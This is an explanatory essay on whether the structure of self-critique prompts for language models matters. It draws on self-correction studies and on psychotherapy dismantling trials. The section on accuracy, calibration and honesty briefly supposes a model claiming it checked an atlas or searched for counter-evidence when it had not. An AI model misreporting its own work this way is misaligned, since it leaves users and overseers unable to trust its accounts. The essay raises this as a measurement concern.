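# Self-critique prompts for language models: does their structure matter, or only that the model reflects?

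## What self-critique prompts are and what is in dispute

A self-critique prompt is an instruction to a language model to examine its own answer and revise it if it finds a fault. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. That text, called the prompt, can include the model's own previous answer. Self-critique prompts range from "are you sure?" to a page of numbered steps. The dispute is over whether detailed steps have any effect beyond that of a short question.

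### The draft, critique, revise loop

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the early methods, divides correction into three roles: a language model produces an output, a critic gives feedback on it, and a refiner uses the feedback to repair it. In self-critique, one model fills all three roles, and only the prompt changes between them.

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out a version that later studies keep returning to. It needs three prompts and no further training. Write M for the model, x for the task, y for an answer and f for feedback:

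- Draft: y₀ = M(drafting prompt, x)
- Critique: fₜ = M(feedback prompt, x, yₜ)
- Revise: yₜ₊₁ = M(revision prompt, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

The last two lines repeat until the feedback contains a signal to stop or the loop reaches a set number of rounds, which was at most four in the experiments. The prompt for each revision includes all earlier drafts and feedback.

Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, but by at most 0.2 points on mathematics. Madaan and colleagues attribute the small gain in mathematics to the critique step. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on the maths problems was that everything looked good, and the loop cannot fix an error that the critique misses. The average may also overstate the method's benefit. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that the gain on one of the seven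 tasks came from a poor drafting prompt, which the later prompts made up for.

Some versions skip the written critique and ask for a better answer directly. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) used this two-step form for logic puzzles and word games and the three-step form for harder reasoning questions. It did not test both forms on the same questions, so its results cannot show whether writing out the critique helped. The loop is still in everyday use. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's customer guide for its Claude models, describes draft, review and refine as the most common way to chain prompts.

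### One question, two prompts

Suppose someone asks a model which country has the most time zones, and the draft answer is "Russia, with eleven". That is a natural answer, and it is wrong if overseas territory counts, because France then has twelve. (The example is invented, and so are the replies that follow.)

The person might type "please reconsider your answer", a generic instruction that doesn't say what to look for. The model may answer Russia again, or it may take the French territories into account. It may also treat the request as a hint that the draft was wrong and switch to the United States, which is no better. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often abandoned correct answers on multiple-choice questions, and suspected that the review prompt itself had pushed the model towards another option.

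Or the person might use a structured scaffold, a self-critique prompt divided into named steps that the model must work through:

1. State the claim your answer makes.
2. List the assumptions it depends on.
3. Look for evidence against it.
4. Rate your confidence from 0 to 100.
5. Keep the answer or revise it.

If the critique works, the model writes at step 2 that it counted only each country's main territory. With that assumption written down, it brings up French Polynesia and Réunion at step 3, lowers its confidence in Russia to 25 at step 4, and gives France as its final answer, with a note on how the count works. If the critique fails, the model completes every step but misses the error. It lists the assumption that its figures are up to date, reports no evidence against Russia, rates its confidence at 95 and keeps its answer.

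Even if the scaffold corrected the error, the cause would be unclear. The scaffold is longer than "please reconsider" and makes the model write more before it settles on an answer. It also suggests more strongly that something may be wrong, and it happens to mention assumptions, which is where this error lay. Any of these differences could explain a single success, and a second "please reconsider" might also have led the model to France.

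### Three things that go by the name of reflection

Both prompts in the example come after the model's answer, as in much of the research on self-critique. Huang and colleagues, for example, had a model answer a question, review its answer, and then answer the question again, given the review. One of their review prompts began "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect."

Self-critique can also be a step inside an agent, which is a model that a program runs repeatedly so that it can take an action such as running code or searching the web, read the result, and choose what to do next. Reflexion, a method from 2023, uses written self-critique this way. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, point out that in Reflexion's game and coding experiments the feedback came from the game environment or from a program that executed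 the code, so the critique could use new information. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, ran Reflexion with and without outside tools on a set of questions that require combining several facts. Average accuracy across models was 80.8% with no correction, 88.0% with Reflexion and tools, and 69.5% with Reflexion alone. The samples were small, around 100 questions, but a gap of more than 18 points between the two versions is unlikely to be due to chance. An agent's improvement after "reflecting" is therefore poor evidence that reflection caused it.

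Models now also reason before they answer without being asked to. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese laboratory, trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding only correct final answers and the required format. The model's responses grew longer during training, and at one point its use of the word "wait" while rechecking its steps rose suddenly. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports, however, that the underlying model already wrote phrases like "wait" and "verify the problem" before the reward training began. R1-Zero reflected more often, but more reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

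*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this unrequested reflection corrects an answer. It examined the text that followed the first candidate answer in 3,427 worked mathematics solutions from each of eight reasoning models. More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the output and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. These figures may understate the value of reflection, because many first answers were already right and the count excludes errors that a model caught before it first stated an answer.

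### Why older results are hard to carry over

Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school word problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. The drop measured the effect of review against a baseline of unreviewed answers. A current reasoning model may already review its answer several times before giving it, in which case the same experiment would measure the effect of requesting another review.

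Experimenters cannot always stop a model from reviewing its answer while it thinks. According to Anthropic, thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and several other recent models, although they may still answer easy questions directly. An experiment on such a model can compare different self-critique prompts, but it cannot reliably compare reflection with no reflection.

Some of the newer evidence also conflicts with the older results. Stav and colleagues found that self-correction without outside feedback improved accuracy on every benchmark they tried, when results were pooled over five recent models. On puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula, Mistral Large went from 34.6% to 65.0%. Gains were smaller for the strongest model. On open-ended questions from a hard reasoning benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro Preview rose from 80.9% to 82.3%, while DeepSeek V3.1 rose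 from 35.3% to 47.0%. DeepSeek had more room to improve, but that does not seem to explain the whole difference, because self-correction removed about 18% of its original errors and only about 7% of Gemini's. Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong model may already correct itself while reasoning. Another possibility is that Gemini's errors were harder to correct.

Other results loosely fit this picture. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, compared the instruction "think step by step" with a request for an immediate answer on graduate-level science questions. The instruction raised the average score of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which has no built-in reasoning, by 13.5%. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini gained only about 3%, and a third reasoning model, Gemini Flash 2.5, did slightly worse. These results apply to critique prompts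 only by analogy, because the instruction asks for reasoning before an answer. Tie and colleagues tested critique itself and concluded that reasoning models gain little from it. However, their conclusion depends heavily on results from DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B, which they also class as a reasoning model, improved on most of their datasets.

Vendors' advice has shifted in the same direction, with no published experiments to support it. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for its o-series models, calls step-by-step instructions unnecessary because those models reason internally. Anthropic advises that "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than a hand-written plan. It still recommends asking for a final check against stated criteria, except with Claude Opus 5, where it tells users to delete such instructions because the model checks its work without them. If the right advice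 differs between models from one company, a result from 2023 needs to be repeated on newer models before anyone relies on it.

### Correction with and without outside information

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer without outside information about whether the answer was right. Huang and colleagues introduced the term to distinguish this from experiments in which researchers used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. GPT-3.5 scored 75.8% on its first attempt at a set of commonsense questions. Its score rose to 89.7% when the experimenters used the answer key to stop revision at any correct answer, but fell to 38.1% after one round of revision without the key. Using the key this way prevents the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, so the score can't fall even if the model judges its own work poorly.

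Outside information can come from sources other than an answer key. Pan and colleagues list other trained models, tools such as code interpreters, knowledge sources and automatic quality scores. Even telling a model only that its answer failed counts as outside information. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions that followed a set of rules, had other models grade the results, and then asked each model to explain its failures and try again. In 80.8% of the failures that they had sorted by type, the new attempt broke the same rule as before. The models did not have to detect their own failures, so the study tests repair after a warning, which makes the low success rate more striking.

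### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be correct. Honesty is how closely a model's statements, including those about its own conduct, match what it has grounds to believe.

A prompt can improve one of these and leave the others alone. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 geography questions right and gives 95% confidence for each answer. If a scaffold lowers the stated confidence to 60%, the model is much better calibrated but no more accurate. A model can also correctly answer "France", with a confidence that matches its record on such questions, and falsely add that it checked an atlas when it had no means of opening one. Scaffolds make this kind of falsehood more likely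 to matter because they prompt the model to report on its own work. For example, a model can write "I looked for evidence against this and found none" without having looked.

### Three answers, and what happens when a step goes

One view is that the specific steps in the prompt matter, because listing assumptions or looking for counter-evidence makes the model do something useful that it would otherwise have skipped. A second view is that any prompt to reflect, even "please reconsider", brings the same benefit, if there is one. A third is that the gain comes from extra attempts at the question or from outside information, neither of which requires a critique.

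These answers predict different results when one step is deleted from the scaffold and the rest is kept. If the named steps produce the gain, the effect should depend on which step is deleted. Without step 3, the search for evidence against the answer, the model should repair fewer wrong answers. Deleting the confidence rating should hurt calibration but leave accuracy roughly unchanged. If any reflection works as well, deleting either step should make no difference, and neither should replacing the whole scaffold with a request for a second look. If the gain comes from extra attempts or outside information, deleting a step should reduce it only where that step had prompted a fresh attempt or a search, and supplying the same attempts or search results some other way should restore it.

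In practice, the results of deleting a step from the prompt are hard to interpret. If performance drops, the step may have mattered, or the model may only have written less before answering. If performance doesn't drop, the step may have had no effect, but it's also possible that the model looks for counter-evidence without being told to, or that another step overlaps enough with the deleted one to replace it. Psychotherapy researchers have argued for decades over the same ambiguity in dismantling trials, which compare a full treatment with the same treatment minus one component.

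## What psychotherapy learned by removing parts of treatments

### Taking cognitive therapy apart

Much of that argument goes back to one trial of cognitive therapy, a treatment for depression that the psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed. In Beck's theory, depressed people have deep-seated negative beliefs, or core schemas, and recover when those beliefs change. The treatment has three parts. Behavioural activation gets the patient to do more pleasant activities. Other exercises teach the patient to notice and question automatic negative thoughts. The rest of the treatment tries to change the core schemas.

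In *A component analysis of cognitive-behavioral treatment for depression*, Jacobson, Dobson and colleagues (1996) tested whether all three components were necessary. They randomly assigned 150 outpatients with major depression to activation alone, activation plus the work on automatic thoughts, or the full treatment. According to Beck's theory, the full treatment should have worked best, but the three groups did about equally well at the end of treatment and at follow-up. Over two years, activation alone also prevented relapse about as well as the full treatment.

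The finding has held up in a reanalysis of the 1996 data. Lorenzo-Luaces and Dobson (2019), in *Is Behavioral Activation (BA) More Effective than Cognitive Therapy (CT)*, found that activation and cognitive therapy looked roughly equivalent in mild, moderate and severe depression. They used the method of analysis from a later trial, which had suggested that activation was better for severely depressed patients.

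The three groups can form a dismantling trial, which removes components from a treatment, or an additive trial, which adds a component to one. Both designs make the same comparison, but in practice researchers tend to remove a component when they suspect it is superfluous and to add one when they expect it to help.

The trial also could not test what happens without behavioural activation, because all 150 patients received it. Rehm (2009) argued in *Looking at the Components of Treatment for Depression* that the results do not necessarily show that activation is the essential component. Patients typically improve most in the early weeks of therapy, so whichever component comes first will tend to get the credit.

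### What the pooled trials found

A single trial can miss a real difference by chance, so researchers pooled the results of many trials. The usual measure is d, the difference between two groups' average outcomes divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. Here a positive d means the treatment with more components did better.

In *Where Oh Where Are the Specific Ingredients*, Ahn and Wampold (2001) searched four journals from 1990 to 1999 and found 20 studies with 27 usable comparisons. They included a study only if the smaller treatment was still coherent and credible. The pooled difference was −0.20 (95% confidence interval −0.54 to 0.15). If anything, the fuller treatments did slightly worse, but by an amount well within what chance could produce. Results also varied no more between comparisons than chance would predict.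 Ahn and Wampold concluded that people did not get better because of the specific ingredients, which are the components that should produce a treatment's effect according to its own theory.

Bell, Marcus and Goodlad (2013), in *Are the Parts as Good as the Whole*, repeated the analysis with 66 studies and 3,244 participants. They analysed dismantling and additive trials separately, and distinguished measures of the problem being treated from more general measures. The table gives their results for the problem being treated, with 95% confidence intervals.

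| Design | End of treatment | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Dismantling: full treatment against treatment minus a component | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12), 30 studies | 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.22), 19 studies |
| Additive: treatment plus a component against treatment alone | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.24), 34 studies | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.41), 32 studies |

Removing a component made no detectable difference, and adding one helped a little. Without one outlying study, the effect of adding a component falls to 0.24 at follow-up. If success means doing better than the median patient, that means 56% of patients succeed with the extra component and 44% without it. Extra time with the therapist does not seem to explain the benefit. Most trials that added a component gave both groups the same number of sessions, and the average effect in these trials at the end of treatment was almost identical to the average in trials that added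 sessions.

The evidence that the two designs really produce different results is thin. At the end of treatment the gap between them is 0.13, with a 95% interval of about −0.02 to 0.28 based on the published standard errors. At follow-up the interval just excludes zero, but it includes zero once the outlier is removed. Researchers' expectations could also explain some of the gap, as Bell and colleagues acknowledge. Ten of the 30 dismantling trials removed the side-to-side eye movements from EMDR, a trauma treatment, and many of those ten appear to have been attempts to debunk the eye movements. But the other 20 dismantling trials also averaged 0.01, so excluding the EMDR trials changes little.

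Closer analysis has not confirmed the apparent growth of the additive effect after treatment ended. Bell and colleagues had suggested that added components might have a "sleeper effect", perhaps because patients kept using what they had learned, but had not tested whether the effect was significantly larger at follow-up than at the end of treatment. Flückiger, Del Re and Wampold (2015), in *The sleeper effect*, ran that test on 30 studies. They again found a small benefit at the end of treatment, between 0.17 and 0.23, but no reliable growth afterwards.

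Ahn and Wampold's main result from 2001 depends somewhat on method and sample. When Bell and colleagues reanalysed the same studies with their own procedures, the pooled difference was −0.08 instead of −0.20. Adding later studies from the same four journals moved it to 0.09, which was statistically significant. The average component seems to add between no benefit and a small one.

### The common-factors reading

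In 1936 the psychologist Saul Rosenzweig proposed that very different schools of therapy could all report successes because they shared unstated ingredients, such as the therapist's personality and a consistent system of ideas through which patients could make sense of their troubles. He thought the system could help even if it was not true. His paper took its subtitle from the Dodo in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, who declares after a race that everybody has won and all must have prizes. Psychologists still use the term "Dodo bird verdict" for the claim that all serious therapies work equally well.

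Wampold, Mondin and colleagues (1997), in *A Meta-Analysis of Outcome Studies Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies*, tested the verdict statistically. They included only treatments intended to be therapeutic, which excluded sham treatments designed only as controls. The differences between the included treatments clustered around zero and varied no more than would be expected if the true differences were all zero. Some later evidence is consistent with this. *Efficacy and moderators of cognitive behavioural therapy versus interpersonal psychotherapy*, the protocol for a new review, cites a meta-analysis of nine trials in which those two treatments for depression differed by 0.00, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.12.

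According to the common-factors account, credible treatments work mainly through what they share. Ahn and Wampold list the healing setting, a good working relationship between patient and therapist (the therapeutic alliance), their shared belief in the treatment and its rationale, and the patient's growing confidence and hope. They also quote the psychiatrist Jerome Frank, who denied that technique was irrelevant and advised therapists to learn as many approaches as they found convincing. On this account, the therapist still has to use some technique that the patient finds plausible, but many different techniques can meet that requirement.

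This explains the dismantling results. A patient who receives only behavioural activation still has a therapist, a rationale and a set of tasks, so leaving out the cognitive work should make little difference.

Ahn and Wampold also supported their case with evidence from outside component trials. They pointed out that the strength of the alliance between therapist and patient early in therapy predicts how the patient fares, and that outcomes differ more between therapists giving the same treatment than between treatments. They added that attempts to match treatments to patients' particular deficits, such as giving cognitive therapy to people with irrational beliefs, had not produced the expected advantages.

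This side of the argument depends on correlations much more than the component trials do, because researchers cannot easily assign patients at random to a good or a bad alliance while holding everything else constant. Patients who are already improving may feel better about their therapist, so the alliance may predict improvement partly because improvement strengthens the alliance. Differences between therapists could reflect warmth, but they could equally reflect skill in the specific techniques.

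### Why the null results did not settle it

Most component trials were far too small to detect the effect of removing one ingredient. Bell and colleagues start from an average difference of 0.48 standard deviations between an active therapy and a placebo. Removing one of several ingredients should reduce the benefit by less than that. If the reduction were half as large, a trial would need more than 250 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The trials in their analysis averaged 23 per group, enough to reliably detect only very large differences, of about 0.84 or more. Jacobson's trial was bigger than most, but with about 50 patients in each group it could reliably detect only differences above roughly 0.55.

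By January 2016 there were 16 trials on depression, with 22 comparisons between a fuller and a smaller treatment and an average of 26 patients per group. Only one trial was nearly large enough to detect a clinically worthwhile difference, and it found one in favour of adding training in emotion regulation to cognitive behavioural therapy. The others each had less than a fifth of the patients required. Reviewers checked four standard criteria for a low risk of bias, and only one of the 16 trials met them all. Pooled, the 22 comparisons favour the fuller treatments by 0.21, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.39, but the trials are too small and too weak to establish whether fuller treatments work better.

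Pooling the trials partly answers the objection about power. Bell and colleagues' interval for dismantling trials has an upper limit of 0.12, so the typical removed component is unlikely to have contributed 0.24 at the end of treatment. An average near zero could still hide a few useful components among many useless ones. Ahn and Wampold anticipated this objection and pointed to the lack of variation among their results, but they conceded that their test for variation can have little power when the studies are small, as these were.

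Some of the components may never have been active. Therapy developers often add parts based on clinical intuition, and removing an inert part in a trial provides no evidence about the rest. In the depression trials, the full treatment did better than behavioural activation alone by only about 0.06. In three trials that removed activation instead and kept the cognitive work, the full treatment did better by 0.46. The second figure is only weak evidence, because its interval runs from 0.01 to 0.91 and the trials were at considerable risk of bias. Still, one would expect this pattern if activation were an active ingredient and the cognitive work mostly duplicated its effect.

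Two treatments can also produce equal outcomes through different specific mechanisms. Bell and colleagues give the example of a cancer trial in which chemotherapy plus radiation does no better than either alone. No one would infer from this that the doctor's manner was curing the tumours. In a component trial, both groups always receive some specific ingredients along with the common factors, so a null result can't separate the effects of the two.

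Proponents of common factors also argue that if cognitive and interpersonal therapy reached the same result by different routes, measurements taken during treatment should show beliefs changing first in one and relationships in the other. Ahn and Wampold cite a large trial sponsored by the US National Institute of Mental Health in which the two therapies showed no such difference. This is evidence against the theories behind those two therapies, but weaker evidence against the idea that specific ingredients matter in general, because a technique can work for a reason other than the one its inventor gave.

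### Testing the ingredients separately

The most informative evidence so far comes from *RESiLIENT*, a trial large enough to avoid most of these problems. The trial, reported in *Cognitive behavioral therapy skills via a smartphone app for subthreshold depression* (2025), enrolled 3,936 Japanese adults whose symptoms fell short of major depression. It had nine active groups and three control groups, each with about 328 people. A smartphone app taught each active group one or two of five skills: behavioural activation, cognitive restructuring (correcting negative thoughts), problem solving, assertiveness and better sleep habits.

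The trial used a factorial design, one part of which compared people who learned activation, restructuring, both or neither. After six weeks, activation alone had lowered depression scores by 0.65 standard deviations relative to people still waiting for treatment, restructuring alone by 0.54, and the two together by 0.64.

A dismantling trial comparing the two-skill programme with activation alone would have found no difference among more than 650 people. Researchers might then have concluded, as many did after 1996, that the cognitive work had no effect. Yet restructuring was clearly better than nothing when people learned it alone. It also beat a much tougher control, in which people filled in the depression questionnaire every week and received encouraging emails, by 0.18. So a component can work on its own and still be unnecessary when another is present.

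Some of that redundancy comes from the shared part of the programme. All the active groups had the app, the weekly questionnaire, the emails and the expectation of getting better, so people who learned a second skill didn't gain these again. The investigators estimated this shared effect at 0.18 at week 6, about the same as the effect of a single skill, which ranged from 0.16 to 0.28. By week 26 the shared effect had disappeared, while the skills' own effects were between 0.22 and 0.34. By then, people who had learned two skills were slightly ahead (by 0.08) of those who had learned one. The week-26 analyses were not part of the original plan, so they deserve less weight than the week-6 results.

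The choice of control group mattered as much as the choice of skill. In the analysis that combined all the groups, the effect of behavioural activation at week 6 was 0.63 against people on the waiting list, 0.48 against people who received general health information, and 0.29 against people who completed the weekly questionnaire. Effects were smallest against the questionnaire group for depression, but not for anxiety, sleep or wellbeing. The investigators suggest that filling in a questionnaire repeatedly may improve people's scores on that questionnaire and little else.

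The investigators present their results as evidence against the Dodo bird verdict. That seems too strong for depression itself, because the results are consistent with the five single skills working about equally well. Their effects against the waiting list were between 0.50 and 0.63, with overlapping intervals. The insomnia results are better evidence that a component can affect the specific problem it targets. Only the two programmes that taught sleep habits improved insomnia more than health information did, by 0.33 and 0.27.

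The participants knew what they were receiving and rated their own symptoms, as in most therapy trials. They also had no therapist, so these results provide little evidence about how much the relationship between therapist and patient contributes in therapy that has one. A one-year follow-up came out in June 2026. Kyoto University's announcement, *A study examining the 1-year preventive effect of smartphone-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy* (2026), reports that the therapy can prevent the onset of major depression over that period, but attributes this effect to the therapy as a whole and not to any one skill.

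A second approach reuses existing trials. A component network meta-analysis codes each treatment in a large set of trials by its components, then estimates what each component adds across all the combinations. *Components and Delivery Formats of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Insomnia* (2024), for example, reports an incremental odds ratio for each component, where a value above 1 means that patients whose treatment included the component were more likely to recover. Such analyses have begun to sort components into helpful, neutral and possibly harmful ones, and relaxation training is among the possibly harmful ones. However, many of the comparisons are between trials that differ in more than their components. An earlier analysis of internet-based therapy for depression found strong support for behavioural activation but not for cognitive restructuring, while the smartphone trial,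 which assigned restructuring at random, found that it worked.

### From treatments to prompts

Machine-learning researchers call a dismantling trial an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see what that part contributed. Most of the other concepts also have fairly close counterparts in machine learning.

| In psychotherapy | With self-critique prompts |
|---|---|
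| Full treatment | Structured scaffold |
| Specific ingredient | One named step, such as looking for counter-evidence |
| Dismantling trial | The scaffold against the same scaffold minus one step |
| Additive trial | "Please reconsider" against the same request plus one step |
| Rival credible therapy | A scaffold with different but sensible steps |
| Placebo treatment | A placebo prompt, matched to the scaffold in length and layout but without the supposedly active content |
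| Waiting list | The first answer, with no review |
| Common factors | A second look, more writing, a hint that the answer may be wrong |

In component trials, the smaller treatment was always a credible therapy in its own right, so the results support only a narrow claim about prompts. If prompts behave the same way, a five-step scaffold should do about as well with four steps, or with five different ones. The results don't imply that "please reconsider" would do as well, because a bare request may lack something that all the scaffolds share. The common-factors account allows for this, since it holds that patients need some structured and plausible procedure. Comparing a scaffold only with a bare request would therefore not show whether its particular steps mattered or whether any set of steps would have worked as well.

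Of psychotherapy's lessons, the one about control groups applies most directly to self-critique prompts. Comparing a scaffold with a first answer that the model wasn't asked to review is like comparing a therapy with a waiting list, and tends to make the scaffold look better than it is. A badly written drafting prompt has the same effect, which Huang and colleagues complained about in one of the Self-Refine tasks. Researchers' loyalties can also bias the comparison, since someone who has spent a month refining a scaffold has probably not spent a month on the plain prompt it is compared with.

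A second caution from the smartphone trial is that steps may be redundant. In the time-zone example, either listing assumptions or looking for counter-evidence might have brought up France's overseas territories. Removing only one of those steps would then change nothing, even though either could correct the error alone. To detect this redundancy, an experimenter has to test each step alone as well as remove it, and a factorial design does both in one experiment.

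Repeatedly asking a model to rate its confidence is similar to giving a patient the weekly questionnaire. It may change the numbers the model reports without making the model any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An experimenter can check accuracy against an answer key, but a model's account of how carefully it reviewed its work is more like a patient's self-report and needs some outside check.

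The comparison first fails at the common factors. A model has no alliance with a therapist, and there is no good reason to think it needs hope or faith in the treatment. The right-hand side of the table's last row therefore lists substitutes for the common factors rather than equivalents, and evidence that alliance matters to patients is not evidence that a generic instruction to reconsider will help a model. The substitutes are at least easier to study. An experimenter can vary length and the hint of an error separately, whereas a therapist can't withhold warmth from one group of patients while keeping everything else the same.

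Models are also much better experimental subjects than patients. A patient who has been through cognitive therapy can't go back and try behavioural activation with the same depression, but each new conversation with a model starts from the same trained network, with no memory of the last one unless someone supplies it. The experimenter can test the same question, and even the same draft answer, under every condition and compare the results pair by pair. This avoids the noise that differences between patients add to therapy trials. Large samples are also easier to collect, so studies of prompts need not be inconclusive for lack of participants, as component research often has been for decades.

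However, a large number of runs can also mislead. Running one question a thousand times on one model shows how that model handles that question, but not whether the result holds for other questions or models, so it is not like testing a thousand patients. Ahn and Wampold could at least draw on treatments for headaches, phobias, marital conflict and depression. A study of prompts needs comparable variety before a null result means much beyond its own test set.

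Self-critique prompts also have no real counterpart to follow-up. Patients can keep practising a skill for months after treatment, and in the smartphone trial the effects of the separate skills were clearest at week 26, after the shared effects had faded. A critique prompt does not alter the trained network, so its effect ends with the conversation unless someone saves the lesson and supplies it again. Any benefit of a named step therefore has to show up in the current answer, which corresponds to the stage before follow-up, when specific and shared effects were hardest to tell apart in the therapy trials.

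## The case that the named steps do the work

If a named step helps, it is probably because models make different kinds of mistakes and each kind needs its own check. Redoing the arithmetic exposes a wrong sum but not a hidden assumption, such as leaving out overseas territories when counting time zones, because the count may be correct for the territory it covers. The prompt "Please reconsider" leaves the choice of check to the model. The easiest check is to reread the draft, and a model often rates its own draft as plausible.

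A vague request also tends to produce a vague critique, which is less useful to the model when it revises. In an example from Madaan and colleagues, "Avoid repeated calculations in the for loop" identifies a fault in the code and implies the repair, whereas "improve the efficiency of the code" only restates the goal. When they examined a small sample of cases in which their critique-and-revise loop had failed, the cause was nearly always a bad critique. The critique pointed to the wrong place in 33% of the failures and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model received good feedback and carried it out badly in only 6%. A prompt that produces better critiques should therefore produce better answers.

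In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) saw what may be the same problem in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. When they repeatedly asked it to refine its answers without saying what was wrong, the amount of reasoning fell by about 70% after the first answer, and the model used far fewer of the phrases that accompany self-correction. In one example, by the third turn it was mostly confirming that its existing solution was consistent. Some of the drop in reasoning is natural, since checking a solution takes less work than finding one. They did not test whether named steps would have reduced the drop.

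### Specific, generic and no feedback

In the original Self-Refine experiments, Madaan and colleagues directly tested the effect of specific feedback. On three of their seven tasks, they compared their usual detailed feedback with generic feedback and with no feedback. In the no-feedback condition, the model still revised its answer several times, but without a critique.

| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
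|---|---|---|---|
| Making code run faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

The code scores are the percentage of programs that the model sped up, and the other two are the percentage of outputs that judges preferred. Specific feedback scored highest on every task and no feedback scored lowest, as the named-steps view predicts. But two of the three gaps between specific and generic feedback are too small to mean much. The 1.5-point gap on the code task is 15 of 1,000 programs, and the 2.4-point gap on the acronym task is six of 250 acronyms. The acronym result also fits the view poorly, because the feedback prompt for that task was the closest to a structured scaffold. It had the model rate each acronym on named qualities such as ease of pronunciation and relation to the title.

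That leaves sentiment reversal, where the 12-point gap is well beyond chance. But the specific feedback prompt included worked examples of detailed criticism, which may have shown the model what a successful rewrite looks like. The experiment used ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 and left out mathematics, the task where feedback had helped least.

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) tests a procedure in which a small model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, revises each over four rounds, and takes the most common final answer as its result. In each round, the model extends or rewrites the solution, criticises it, and uses the criticism to correct it. When the model corrected solutions without criticising them first, accuracy fell in nine of ten comparisons, covering two models and five test sets, and stayed the same in the tenth.

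Removing the critique consistently lowered accuracy, but the losses were small. The largest, 6.7 percentage points, was a loss of two problems in a 30-problem competition. On the largest set, of 500 problems, the weaker model solved 12 fewer without the critique and the stronger model six fewer. Bilal and colleagues conclude that the critique supplied useful feedback and did more than lengthen the output. Their design can't establish this, because removing the critique also removed one of the three model calls in each round without replacing it. The comparison also tested only whether having a critique helps, so it provides no evidence about whether one kind of critique works better than another.

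### Checking without sight of the draft

Better evidence for a particular step comes from a method for catching factual errors. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model draft an answer, write questions to check its facts, answer those questions, and then revise the draft. In one example, the model is asked for politicians born in New York, and its draft includes Hillary Clinton. It then writes a question about where she was born, answers Chicago, and removes her from the list.

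The model can answer the check questions in the same prompt as the draft or in separate prompts that leave the draft out. Dhuliawala and colleagues expected separate prompts to work better, because language models tend to repeat text already in the prompt. If the draft says Clinton was born in New York, for example, the model may write that again. The researchers tested both versions on Llama 65B, a model from early 2023, without a search engine or other outside source.

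| Task | Measure | No checking | Draft in view | Draft hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People by profession and birthplace | Precision | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Members of Wikipedia categories | Precision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Short factual questions | F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Biographies | Facts supported by sources | 55.9% | 60.8% | 63.7% |

Precision is the share of listed items that are correct, and F1 combines precision with the share of correct items that the model found. Hiding the draft improved the score on all four tasks, but only slightly on three. The list tasks had only 55 or 56 questions each.

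On the first task, about 17% of the names in the drafts were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. Checking could work because the narrow questions brought out information the model had failed to use when producing a list. This is close to what the named-steps view requires, which is a check that targets one kind of error and succeeds where the original attempt failed.

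Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied how the model checked its draft. Open questions ("Where was she born?") gave a precision of 0.22 on the Wikipedia categories, against 0.19 for yes-or-no questions. In examples from ChatGPT, they noticed that the model tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question proposed. When the model could see the draft while answering, both kinds scored 0.15. On biographies, the share of supported facts rose from 63.7% to 71.4% when they added a step in which the model explicitly compared each check answer with the draft before revising. Deleting doubtful statements doesn't seem to explain this gain, since multiplying the percentages by the average number of facts suggests that supported facts per biography rose from about 7.5 to 8.8, while unsupported ones fell from about 4.2 to 3.5.

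Deletion does explain much of the method's overall benefit. The unchecked biographies contained about 9.3 supported facts, slightly more than any of the checked versions. On the first list task, hiding the draft cut the number of wrong names by almost three-quarters, but also cut the number of correct ones by about a third.

These are still the best results in favour of named steps, because the model received no outside information and the design of a step changed the outcome. They have two main weaknesses. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared forms of checking with each other and with no checking, but never with a plain request to reconsider. The better versions also used more calls to the model, one for each question and another for each comparison with the draft.

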